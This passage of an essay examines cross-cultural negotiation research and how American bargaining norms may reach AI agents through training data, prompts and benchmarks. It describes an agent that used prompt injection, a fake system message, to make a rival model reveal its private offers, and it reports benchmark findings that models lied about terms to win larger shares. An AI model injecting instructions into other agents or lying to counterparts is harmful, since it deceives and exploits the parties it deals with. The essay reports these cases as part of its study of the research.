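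Adair, Okumura and Brett compared these two routes in 2001, using transcripts of American, Japanese and mixed pairs negotiating. According to Brett and Crotty, the Americans relied more on telling each other their priorities, while the Japanese tended to infer them from the pattern of proposals and counterproposals. In the mixed pairs, the Japanese adapted to the American style, but the Americans still did not understand their counterparts' priorities, and these pairs achieved lower joint gains than same-country pairs.

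An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, Brett and Okumura (1998) found that mixed pairs were worse at recognizing a compatible issue, one on which both sides want the same thing. With the Honda, this would be like the buyer and seller haggling over the sale date when both want to close today.

A larger 2005 study by Adair and Brett grouped countries by how people communicate. In "low-context" cultures, people tend to take words at face value, and in "high-context" cultures they read more of the meaning from the situation. Brett and Crotty report that the study included 89 pairs from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States, 102 pairs from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand, and 45 mixed pairs. Adair and Brett divided each transcript into quarters. The low-context pairs exchanged more questions and answers throughout, and the high-context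 pairs exchanged more offers in the first three quarters. By the last quarter, the low-context pairs had caught up on offers.

Pairs that exchanged information in the first half, by either method, had higher joint gains than the others. The mixed pairs mostly used questions and answers but had trouble turning what they learned into offers. This suggests that low-context negotiators use offers to put together what they already know, while high-context negotiators also use them to find things out. A coach that treats an early offer only as an anchor would miss its use in gathering information.

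Kellogg Insight's *A Choreographer's Cues* (2007) reports Brett's advice that direct negotiators should learn to read the other side's offers, because some counterparts are reluctant to answer questions. Brett teaches students to track the offers and draw a picture of how the negotiation is progressing. This skill seems easier to automate than tact, since software can record every offer and show which terms have changed.

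The main weakness of the 2005 study is its broad categories. Brett and Crotty acknowledge that Adair and Brett did not report differences between countries within each category, though they argue that large differences would have hidden the overall pattern.

### Packages for people who don't trust each other

The indirect route needs offers that cover more than one issue, because a negotiator learns nothing about the rack from a string of prices for the Honda. Yao and colleagues call these multi-issue offers and propose them as a way for people with little trust to reach joint gains. A negotiator who makes such an offer concedes on one issue only in return for something on another, and so gives away less than by answering a question about priorities.

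They first pooled 42 samples, with 1,728 pairs or groups of negotiators, from 25 papers. They measured the link between types of offers and joint gains on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Type of offer | All samples | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several issues together | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| One issue at a time | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.03 |

This is better cross-cultural evidence than exists for most negotiating advice. However, only five samples from outside the West contributed to the non-Western figure of 0.35, and only three to the −0.03. The figures are also correlations, and some of the causation could run in reverse, because people who have already found a good trade will naturally propose it as a package.

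Yao and colleagues then studied 96 Chinese senior managers who negotiated the sale of a cartoon series, covering price, financing, the number of runs and a second cartoon. Those who trusted people less made more multi-issue offers. Successful pairs tended to make more of these offers by the second quarter of the negotiation, often one-sided ones, and to propose more real trades by the last quarter. This is probably because they learned something from each rejected offer about what the other side would not give up.

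In an experiment with 138 Chinese undergraduates, the researchers told some participants that their counterpart had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and others that the counterpart's honesty was uncertain. The less trusting pairs used more packages (multi-issue offers), and average joint gains were almost identical (4.65 with low trust and 4.66 with high trust). However, in both Chinese studies, packages led to more accurate insight only among people who tended to look at relationships between things rather than at each thing separately, which Yao and colleagues measured with a picture-matching task. It isn't clear that an American buyer who switched to packages would learn as much from them.

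ACE can't teach this route, and its rules could even discourage it. It extracts prices from a user's messages by prompting GPT-4 to "give the dollar amount and nothing else". Suppose the buyer last offered $12,000 and the seller is asking for $13,400, so the next offer has to be below $12,700. An offer of $12,500 for the car passes, but an offer of $12,750 for the car with a roof rack fails, even though the two deals are worth the same to a buyer who would otherwise pay $250 for a rack. Shea and colleagues designed ACE for bargaining over a single price, so this is a limit of the tool rather than an error. But real sellers have roof racks, winter tires and preferred dates, and a user trained on ACE may not think to mention them.

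### Early offers and late ones

ACE advises the buyer to name a price before the seller does, and research on anchoring gives that advice some support when price is the only issue. With several issues, an early offer can end the discussion before the parties discover a trade. *Good things come to those who wait* (2013) reports three experiments in which late first offers led to more creative agreements, meaning ones that better met the parties' underlying interests. In the two experiments that controlled for how long the negotiation lasted, late offers worked because people exchanged more information first, not merely because they talked for longer.

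Talking first and making offers later may not work everywhere. Adair, Weingart and Brett (2007) examined transcripts from 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs. Brett and Crotty report that early offers were associated with higher joint gains for the Japanese pairs and lower joint gains for the American pairs, while exchanging information before the first offer showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute this difference to early offers starting the exchange of information in Japan but setting an anchor in the United States.

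The study included only forty pairs, and the negotiators chose when to make their offers. Japanese pairs who delayed their offers may have done so because the negotiation was already going badly. The experiments on late offers provide stronger evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the timing. Repeating them in Japan would show whether the reversal is real. There is decent evidence that early offers can hurt when negotiators use them only to anchor, and suggestive evidence that they can help when both sides know how to interpret them.

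### Twenty groups, one bargaining game

Graham and colleagues ran the widest test of cooperative bargaining, using a game played in twenty cultures. The game's three products were worth different amounts to the buyer and the seller, so pairs could earn more in total by trading a concession on one product for a concession on another. Pairs had an hour and took 35 minutes on average.

Participants rated their own approach on a scale from self-interested to problem-solving. Graham and colleagues estimated how these ratings were linked to profits and to each other, with 0 meaning no link. An asterisk in this selection marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

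| Group | People | Partner's problem-solving and own profit | Own problem-solving and own profit | Own problem-solving and partner's problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 | 0.28* | −0.01 | 0.29* |
| Spain | 56 | 0.38* | −0.32* | 0.11 |
| Tianjin, China | 40 | 0.37* | 0.01 | 0.44* |
| Taiwan | 52 | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.57* |
| Japan | 44 | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.36* |
| South Korea | 40 | 0.05 | 0.45* | 0.32* |
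| Mexico | 68 | 0.01 | −0.23* | 0.27* |
| United Kingdom | 44 | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Iran | 86 | −0.22 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Americans earned more when their partner took a problem-solving approach. This link was almost absent in Japan and Mexico. The estimate for Iran was negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The British estimate was also negative, so the differences don't separate Western countries from the rest. Estimates also differed within China, at 0.37 in Tianjin and 0.05 in Guangzhou, in the south.

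A coach can change only its user's behavior, so the last two columns are more useful than the first. The American figures fit the standard classroom argument for openness quite well. Cooperative Americans earned no less themselves, their partners tended to cooperate too, and having a cooperative partner went with higher profits. In Spain, cooperative negotiators earned less, and their partners were hardly more cooperative in return. In South Korea, cooperative negotiators earned more. An American instructor who promises students that openness will raise their profits may therefore be right about Los Angeles but wrong about Madrid.

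The results are also consistent with the indirect route. The Japanese pairs made the highest joint profits of all twenty groups, even though a partner's problem-solving approach had little to do with what each person earned. Graham and colleagues attribute these profits to the long-term relationships that Japanese buyers and sellers take for granted. Skill at reading offers might also explain them, but the study did not measure it.

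In all twenty groups, people who liked their partner more were also more satisfied with the deal. The estimated link ranged from 0.27 in Spain to 0.92 in Guangzhou. It was probably inflated because the questions about liking and satisfaction were next to each other on the questionnaire. Graham and colleagues subtracted 0.20 from every estimate as a rough correction, and fourteen of the twenty were still above 0.20. Even so, people may have remembered their partner more kindly because they were satisfied with the deal.

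These numbers can't support precise advice about any country. Most of the groups had between 40 and 80 people, and the smallest had 32. Participants rated their own approach and may have understood "solving a mutual problem" differently. The researchers collected the Japanese data in 1979 and the Iranian data in 2015, while their newest American data are from 1991. American profits stayed level across seven rounds of collection, but those rounds can't show whether profits changed after 1991. With twenty groups and six links for each, a few striking estimates would turn up by chance.

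### "Sorry" and "no"

The videotaped part of the same study shows how often people refused outright. Six negotiators per group are too few to represent a country, but the researchers found that the mix of statements was nearly identical to that in larger samples of American and Russian sellers, about 30 from each country. They did not make this comparison for the counts of "no" or of silences. All figures except the share of questions are averages per 30 minutes.

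| Group | Uses of "no" | Silences of 10 seconds or more | Questions, as a share of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41.9 | 0 | 22% |
| Spain | 23.2 | 0 | 17% |
| Iran | 12.4 | 0 | 11% |
| Germany | 6.7 | 0 | 11% |
| United States | 4.5 | 1.7 | 20% |
| Mexico | 4.5 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Japan | 1.9 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Tianjin, China | 1.5 | 2.3 | 34% |

The Americans said "no" far less often than the Brazilians, and were much closer to the Japanese. So a blunt refusal that sounded normal in São Paulo might startle an American, and the usual contrast between direct Americans and indirect foreigners leaves out foreigners who are more direct than Americans. Part of the gap may be grammatical, because the Portuguese and Spanish words for "no" also mean "not". But that can't explain why the Spaniards used the word five times as often as the Mexicans.

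Questions made up equal shares of what the Americans and the Japanese said, although the theory of direct and indirect communication predicts that Americans, who learn by asking, would ask more than the Japanese, who learn by reading offers. The Germans, whom Adair and Brett count as direct, asked about a third as many questions as the negotiators from Tianjin. Both sets of results can be right, because Graham and colleagues counted every question, including those that press for a concession, while Adair and Brett looked at exchanges of information. Still, a coach shouldn't assume that a Chinese seller will dislike being asked questions. Across the fifteen groups, those that asked more questions also reported more satisfaction and liked their partners more.

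ACE's ban on apologies is harder to defend. The "sorry" in "Sorry the most I can do is $13,100" softens a refusal without admitting fault, which is useful when a bare refusal would embarrass the other person. It may also sound less weak in some places than in others. Brett and Crotty describe a study by Gelfand and colleagues in which Japanese participants were more inclined than Americans reading about the same conflicts to see blame on both sides and a need to compromise. Someone who assumes that both sides share the blame might hear an apology as ordinary courtesy, though no experiment in this literature has tested that.

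Barry and Friedman found in 1998 that extroverted and agreeable negotiators in the United States got less for themselves in price bargaining. For such people, advice to be firmer is sensible. But when Liu, Friedman and Chi compared Americans with Chinese negotiators in 2005, these traits did not have the same effect in both groups. According to Brett and Crotty, concern for harmony, face and long-term relationships mattered for the Chinese but not for the Americans. ACE's prompt may therefore treat an American weakness as universal.

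Hajo Adam of the business school INSEAD points out that studies of expressed anger, happiness and disappointment in negotiation have also relied almost exclusively on North Americans and Western Europeans.

Firmness isn't always the best choice for Americans, either. In *Tandem Anchoring*, Ames and Mason found that some offers that give a range, such as "$10,000 to $10,500", improve the relationship without producing a worse deal. One reason is that an extreme counteroffer seems ruder after a range than after a single figure. The benefit depends on how wide and how extreme the range is, but a buyer can sound flexible without getting a worse price. ACE's advice to avoid "expressing uncertainty" would discourage this.

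The strongest argument for teaching firmness comes from the workplace. Shea and colleagues cite research, some of it by Morris, which found that assertive speech varies with cultural and ethnic background, that it partly explains ethnic differences in promotion to leadership, and that training can improve it. This research addresses the "Asian leadership gap" in the United States, so someone who grew up with a more indirect style and now works for an American company might benefit more from ACE than most users do. The same person may need the opposite advice when negotiating with a supplier back home, because the audience is different.

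### Which parts of the advice travel

The best candidate for a universal rule is to learn the other side's priorities. In *Culture and Joint Gains in Negotiation*, Brett, Adair and colleagues (1998) asked whether the strategies that create joint gains between Americans, such as sharing information and avoiding displays of power, are also used in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Brazil. The results for cultural values were unclear. Adair, Brett and colleagues later reported in *Culture and negotiation strategy* that, of the five values and norms measured, only norms about sharing information were directly linked to joint gains. The evidence on offers suggests that negotiators can learn priorities in more than one way, so a coach should give credit for a package offer that reveals priorities as well as for a good question.

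Graham and colleagues' recordings support the same conclusion. The fifteen groups used similar mixes of promises, questions, threats and other statements, with an average correlation of 0.935 between pairs of groups. They differed much more in manner, such as how often people said "no", fell silent or talked over each other. If this pattern holds in larger samples, advice about what to communicate should apply across cultures better than advice about how to sound.

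The advice to give reasons is mostly about what to communicate, and a reason can help a seller anywhere understand an offer. But which reasons persuade is likely to vary, and none of these studies compared them across cultures. The case for mentioning an alternative in every culture is weaker, because its effect depends on whether the seller sees alternatives as a source of power. The case for banning apologies everywhere is the weakest. A buyer in any country can hold to a price limit, but whether to apologize while doing so depends on the listener.

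## How the same norms reach agents through data, prompts and benchmarks

A negotiating agent can bargain in the American style without receiving a rubric like ACE's. The style could come from advice in the model's training text, from datasets of negotiations, from the person who writes the agent's prompt, or from the scores developers use to compare agents. We can easily show that American material enters by each of these routes, but its effect on how an agent bargains is much harder to establish. Evidence of such an effect is far better for prompts than for training text.

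### Training text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. A large model has almost certainly learned from some of the summaries, reviews and course notes on *Getting to Yes*. An agent built on such a model might make an ambitious first offer, ask about interests or mention its alternatives without being told to. ChatGPT's advice on asking for a raise may be an example, since it included parts of an American negotiation framework that nobody had requested.

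Some indirect evidence suggests that models come with habits of this kind. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that MIT organized in 2025, in which 278 people wrote prompts for agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The organizers began every prompt with the instruction "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation". In pilot tests, agents followed their designers' strategies significantly more closely with this preface than without it, so the model probably had tendencies that competed with the prompts. The pilot doesn't identify those tendencies, though, and the instruction doesn't remove what the model has learned about negotiation.

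Studies disagree on how models tend to bargain when given less direction. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four language models with human negotiators, with and without market information and under six balances of power. People adapted to the situation, while the models anchored at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their leverage. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several frontier models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. The language models earned about as much as the people but traded conservatively.

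A Honda buyer who opened at the favorable end of that range, $12,500, would still be $1,850 above the highest opening offer that ACE accepts, even though anchoring at the extremes seems to follow American negotiation teaching.

Another experiment shows how little it can matter that a model has read the textbook. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash play buyer and seller. In English, when the buyer had no instructions about style and the seller was in no hurry, only 4 of 36 negotiations ended in a deal. In 28 of the 32 failures the buyer walked out, typically within eight turns, after treating its target price as a hard limit. The difference between a target price and a walk-away price is one of the first things an American course teaches, and Gemini could surely explain it if asked. (The scenarios give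 each side a target but no separate walk-away price, which makes the mistake easier to understand.)

So even when a framework appears in the training text and a model bargains the way business schools teach, the framework may not be the cause. Hard openings could also come from haggling scenes in novels, from later training that rewarded winning, or from the model's own reasoning that a low opening leaves room to concede. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two small models that are identical except that one's training text omits negotiation advice, then compare how they bargain. None of these three studies varied the training text.

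### A dataset built on American classified ads

Datasets are narrower than training text and easier to inspect. CraigslistBargain, which He He and colleagues introduced in 2018, is named after Craigslist, an American classified ads website. The dataset covers housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Each scenario has a listing price and separate private targets for the buyer and seller.

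This setup assumes that buyer and seller treat a posted price as a starting point and discuss one item, with no mutual acquaintance or future purchase to consider. An agent trained on such conversations might learn to expect a public price from which both sides move a moderate distance. It would then be poorly prepared for the bazaar where Adam Galinsky bought two rugs for a small fraction of the asking price.

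The dataset's norms also differ from those of the American classroom. ACE advises negotiators to name the first price, but a buyer here can't, because the seller has in effect already done so in the listing. An agent trained on Craigslist data would therefore learn to do what ACE marks as a mistake. "American" data can teach an agent different tactics depending on whether it comes from a course or a marketplace.

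The dataset is still in use. Eom and Khandwekar took their 12 scenarios from it, two from each category, and their seller always opens at the listing price. To compare English with Korean, they translated the items but kept the American locations and dollar prices. They rightly describe the result as a translated US marketplace, not a Korean one, because a reader who saw only "tested in Korean" might assume the setting was Korean too.

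Eom and Khandwekar score the agreed price on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's. If a buyer wants a bike for $80 and the seller wants $120, a price of $90 scores 0.25. They also count how many negotiations end in a deal, but they don't measure whether the seller would do business with the buyer again.

They used the scenarios as a test and didn't train a model on them, so the experiment can't show what an agent would learn from the data. Training on negotiation data can change an agent. The MBA-based benchmark PieArena cites earlier work in which targeted training made language models better negotiators. But if a model gets better prices after training on American listings, the price alone can't show whether it learned arithmetic, patience or local custom.

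### What designers write in the prompt

Prompts provide the clearest evidence because researchers can read and change them. In Eom and Khandwekar's English negotiations, buyers reached a deal 98.6% of the time when instructed to concede readily, compared with 25.0% when given no instruction about style. But when the seller was in no hurry, these cooperative buyers paid an average of 0.94 on the price scale, nearly everything the seller wanted. Buyers instructed to anchor on their target and concede slowly reached a deal 34.0% of the time, somewhat more often than buyers with no style instruction.

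The MIT competition tested prompts on a much larger scale, with 180,098 negotiations. In a preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. For the final, 197 people each submitted an agent, and every agent met every other in both roles. The agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The organizers scored them on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created with the other side, the impression they left on the other side, and their speed.

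Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's. The instructions to GPT-4.5 gave setting anchors, using one's alternative to a deal and handling counteroffers as examples of dominance. The examples of warmth were keeping up rapport, showing empathy and leaving the counterpart satisfied. The two scales therefore sort much of what an American negotiation course teaches into two categories. The competition can show which category helped agents more, but the analysis had no third category for tactics from elsewhere.

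| Outcome | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Value claimed on price, counting impasses | More | More |
| Points earned on contracts, counting impasses | More | No significant effect |
| Points earned on contracts, deals only | Fewer | More |
| Joint gains on contracts, counting impasses | More | No significant effect |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No significant effect |

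Warm agents did well because they reached deals, although they got slightly worse terms in their contract deals. Between 31% and 37% of the negotiations in each exercise of the final ended in an impasse. An impasse was worth nothing in the price negotiations and 500 points in the contract negotiations, where even the lowest-scoring agents averaged more than 1,200.

This complicates ACE's preference for firmness over warmth. In the competition, dominance helped agents claim value, but so did warmth once the analysis included failed negotiations. A coach that scores only the price of completed deals will tend to overrate firmness.

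MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two contrasting entries. One designer told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also to use what it learned from listening to extract all the value it could. It did well at claiming value, creating value and pleasing its counterparts. It is hard to call this agent simply warm, because its designer wanted the warmth as a way to get information.

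The results on warmth are correlations. Designers chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. Every agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the competition measured what that model responds to. Even the satisfaction ratings came from AI counterparts. In a separate check with 228 comparisons, such ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of human negotiators, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that the findings extend to people. That seems too confident for people in general, and more so for people in countries where researchers haven't tested it.

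Of the 278 designers, 26.3% gave the United States as their home country, 18.3% were from Europe, 10.1% from India, 6.1% from elsewhere in Asia, 4.7% from Latin America, and 2.2% each from Africa and the Middle East. The rest gave another answer or none.

Entrants from different countries may still have been taught negotiation in similar ways. The organizers recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, and the Program on Negotiation describes the entrants as negotiation experts, students and faculty. An entrant from Mumbai might have learned from the same textbooks as one from Boston. The article's main analysis relates results only to warmth and dominance, so it can't show whether designers from different countries wrote different kinds of prompts, or whether those prompts performed differently.

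### Old theory and a new trick

Some human theory clearly entered the competition through prompts. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to reason in writing before every negotiation and hide this reasoning from the other side. This preparation covered its role and goals, the importance of each issue, price limits including a walk-away point, the counterpart's likely priorities, and a choice of strategy. Vaccaro and colleagues trace these steps to standard works, including a textbook whose three authors also wrote the one behind ACE's price rules.

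NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations and ranked second for counterpart satisfaction. This is good evidence that classroom advice on preparation can work for an AI. It isn't conclusive, because no otherwise identical agent reasoned in writing without the classroom checklist, so the extra reasoning may have helped regardless of the theory behind it. Preparation is also among the least culturally specific things that American courses teach.

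They also relate the results for warmth to the advice in *Getting to Yes* to separate the people from the problem, and the results for dominance to older research on assertiveness. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were associated with impasse. The findings fit both theories, but an agent could have behaved this way even if its designer had never heard of either.

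Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", relied on prompt injection, a technique that no business school taught. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final, and promising that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Many human negotiators would not take this request seriously, but language models learn to follow instructions. The agent obtained enough private information to become one of the best at claiming value.

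The second half of the agent's name refers to Chris Voss, author of the popular American book *Never Split the Difference*. Once the agent had stolen information about what its counterpart would accept, it answered worse offers with a question that Voss recommends, "how am I supposed to do that?" The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

This is evidence against the idea that agents simply inherit their tactics from American teaching. The injection worked because of how language models handle instructions, and a designer anywhere could have found it by experiment. The tactic may also become outdated quickly, since the victims all ran on one small model from 2024 and developers can train newer models to resist it. As agents bargain with each other more, tactics that exploit software could matter more than those designers took from textbooks.

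### Scores, and what "MBA-level" means

Scores influence agents through the people who write their prompts. Entrants in the MIT competition knew the scoring criteria, and after the preliminary round they learned how their agents had performed. Vaccaro and colleagues tracked 157 people across both rounds and found that their prompts became more dominant and less warm on average, although warmth was associated with better results. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that many participants had assumed a ruthless bot would do best. The preliminary round may also have misled them, because the agents negotiated only over price, where dominance is most useful. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so the prompts might have shifted anyway.

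One of the four criteria, speed, also favors the custom of getting straight to business. The organizers measured speed by the number of messages, with fewer counting as better. An agent that sent three messages about its counterpart's family before mentioning the chair would be at a disadvantage unless the chat improved its other scores.

PieArena is closer to a formal exam. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, adapted scenarios from MBA negotiation courses at an elite business school. They started with 326 chat models and ended with 13, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Baidu. (The newest, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now about a year old.) Part of the screening was a property purchase in which no deal could suit both sides, and models had to walk away from it reliably. The main scenarios were these:

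| Scenario | What the parties negotiate | Who plays |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Service Quote | The price of an urgent job | Models against other models |
| SnyderMed | Six terms of a job offer | Students in pairs, and each model against a copy of itself |
| Hire Talent | Seven terms of a job offer | Students against GPT-5, and models against other models |
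| IP License | A payment now and another if regulators approve a product | Models against other models |

Each side has private instructions and up to six rounds of messages. Scoring starts with each party's gain over its alternative to a deal. The sum of the two gains is the "total pie", and each party's fraction of it is its "pie share". If the Honda sells for $12,700, the buyer gains $800 and the seller $200, so the total pie is $1,000 and the buyer's share is 80%.

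To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues estimate a skill score for each one from all its negotiations with other models:

expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + speaking-order effect + role effect)

The logistic function converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. Two equally skilled models should therefore split the pie evenly unless one has the better role or benefits from the speaking order. The ranking adjusts for both, which is an improvement over counting wins.

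The human comparison comes from 167 sessions with students at the end of their negotiation course. In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87% of the largest possible pie. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%.

When students sold a property to GPT-5, the model took about 60% of the value being divided. Students had just received extra coaching on multi-issue bargaining when they began the seven-issue job negotiation. They took slightly more than half in it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

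The property result is less impressive than it looks because the student was always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer. By the ranking formula, a role effect of about 0.42 would give the buyer 60% even if both sides were equally skilled. Zhu and colleagues correct for such effects when they compare models, but can't do so where nobody switched roles.

The first version of the paper, in February 2026, described the models' performance as "MBA-level". The current abstract makes the narrower claim that a representative frontier agent matches or exceeds the student baseline in these settings. The narrower claim is better because "MBA-level" suggests a general standard of skill, and the students came from one elite American business school. The scenarios came from MBA courses, and the scores measure the two skills such courses teach, creating value and claiming it.

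PieArena has the advantage of being less culturally specific than ACE's rubric of approved moves, because it scores outcomes rather than how an agent negotiates. An agent would get the same credit for the same deal whether it learned its counterpart's priorities by asking, by making package offers or through small talk.

But the choice of outcomes still matters. A model that always divided the pie equally would average 50%, near the middle of a table whose averages ran from 40% for Ernie 4.5 to 58% for GPT-5. The Hong Kong negotiators who understood cooperation as equal division might consider it the best negotiator. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring adds points across issues as if everything were exchangeable, though people may refuse to trade safety for money, for example. Avruch made much the same objection to the American canon twenty years earlier.

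The benchmark also tests joint gains under easy conditions, because a model plays against a copy of itself. This is like negotiating with someone from the same culture, and in earlier experiments American and Japanese negotiators reached higher joint gains in same-culture pairs than in mixed pairs. High joint gains between two copies of GPT-5 don't show that GPT-5 could find the same trades with someone who reveals priorities differently.

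A high share can also go with more lying and a worse reputation, which the ranking does not measure. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to rate how often each model lied and what reputation it would earn. In multi-issue deals, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a somewhat larger share, and those with a better reputation than their opponents tended to take a smaller one. Models often lied more when only price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in the multi-issue scenarios to 50% in the price-only scenario. Zhu and colleagues report these measures beside the ranking, so developers can consider them, but a developer who chose an agent by rank alone would favor behavior that damages relationships.

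PieArena also directly tests written negotiation advice. In its "pro" mode, a model privately tracks the offers and plans each message before writing it. The planning prompt, which reads like course notes, tells the model to "use strategic anchoring to establish concession space" and to trade issues it cares little about for ones it values. With this help, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 80% to 90% of the largest possible pie, and Grok-3 went from 85% to 96%. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 showed no detectable improvement.

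Zhu and colleagues suggest that the best models already had these skills, which would fit with the models having learned them in training. These models were also already close to the maximum, so they had little left to gain. We can't tell from the size of the pie whether anchoring helped, because anchoring affects how the parties divide it.

PieArena's results don't show whether companies train their models to do well on such benchmarks. If companies do, the scoring could shape agents that nobody told to follow an American textbook.

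### Agents already at work

According to MIT Sloan, Walmart, the Danish shipping company Maersk and the British telecoms company Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. Vaccaro and colleagues describe Walmart's system as a way to negotiate contracts with suppliers too numerous for staff to deal with individually. The practice has spread beyond American companies, but it would be a guess to say that these agents export American norms, because neither source describes how they open, explain or concede.

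The competition is an imperfect guide to this work. Its agents kept no memory of each other, while a supplier may face the same company's agent every year. Warmth might help more over repeated deals, or suppliers might learn to give it less weight. Jared Curhan, one of the organizers, also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. A small supplier that depends on a huge retailer could be in this position. A low impasse rate would then be weak evidence that the supplier found the agent's manner acceptable.

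The evidence on consumers comes from research, not from products in use. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. In one negotiation, the user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, getting a discount as a good haggler should, but spending $400 more than the user wanted.

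## What changes when an AI bargains in another language or role

If agents pick up bargaining habits from text, an agent working in Korean might bargain differently from the same agent working in English. Researchers have started to test this by keeping the task fixed and changing the interaction language, the language of the negotiation. A few others have kept the language fixed and told the agent which society it belongs to.

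Behavior changes, sometimes by a lot, but it is much harder to say why. The change might reflect a cultural norm, if the model has learned how Koreans bargain and reproduces it when writing Korean. It might also come from a translation that slightly alters the scenario's meaning, from the wording of the instructions, or from the model being less competent in one of the languages.

### Twelve American listings in two languages

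Eom and Khandwekar's experiment with Gemini is the comparison closest to buying a used Honda. Agents negotiated in English and Korean over 12 Craigslist listings, which kept their American setting when the language changed. Only some sellers urgently needed cash. Two of the 432 attempted negotiations failed for technical reasons. The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

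The gap depended on the buyer's instructions:

| Buyer's instructions | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Concede readily | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Nothing about style | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Hold to the target and concede slowly | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The difference arose after the opening offers. If the results are scaled to a bike that the buyer wants to get for $80 and the seller wants to sell for $120, the average Korean-language buyer opened about $1 higher than the English-language one, which could easily be chance. But the seller then came down about $14 more in Korean than in English, and the buyer came up about $3 less.

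Agreed prices were also lower in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar warn against reading much into this, because the negotiations that ended in deals were not the same in both languages. The warning hardly applies to the buyers who conceded readily, since nearly all of them reached a deal in both languages. Language still affected the price they would have paid for the bike, which was about $118 in English and $108 in Korean with a seller in no hurry, and $110 and $97 with a seller who needed cash.

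Sellers also softened their refusals more often in Korean than in English. A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labeled each message for acts that threaten the other side's face, such as rejecting an offer, and for whether the wording softened them. Sellers softened only 11.7% of these acts in Korean and 3.6% in English. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the reason for the higher agreement rate, but the labels can't establish a cause, as the introduction and results acknowledge. The labels were also only spot-checked informally.

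An explanation that depends less on culture fits part of the data at least as well. Buyers with no instructions about style often walked out because they treated their target price as a hard limit. When the seller was in no hurry, 28 buyers did so in English but only 13 in Korean. Korean therefore had 15 fewer of these walkouts, and it had 14 more deals (18 out of 36, compared with 4 in English). Much of the gap may come from how the model treated its target in each language, and telling the buyer that the target isn't a limit might remove it.

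Gemini translated the text into Korean, and one fluent speaker on the team checked it line by line. In 4 of the 12 listings, Gemini had added friendly closing lines that weren't in the English, such as an invitation to message the seller. Eom and Khandwekar deleted these lines, which could otherwise have accounted for some of the apparent warmth of the Korean negotiations. They translated the instructions as well as the conversation, and they acknowledge that "headstrong" instructions may sound stronger or weaker in Korean.

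When the whole experiment was repeated with Qwen3.7 Flash as the negotiator, the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, though by about $5 on the bike, compared with $14 in the original experiment. The margin of error for the rise in deals extends down to zero, so the language may have had no effect on how often the agents reached a deal. The agents spoke English in 12 of the negotiations meant to be in Korean, but excluding these did not change the result.

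Qwen's language effect was also more even across the three kinds of buyer. In English, Qwen's readily conceding buyers reached a deal only 48.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for Gemini's. With the same English sentence, the two models' deal rates differed by 50 points, twice Gemini's overall language gap.

### Three games in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

For *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English and three Indian languages. They paired each of four models with each of the others, in both orders, and repeated each combination 30 times.

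In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed pool and the other accepts or rejects. In the buy-sell game, the two haggle over a price. In the exchange game, each player starts with a stock of two resources and can trade them.

| Average result | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
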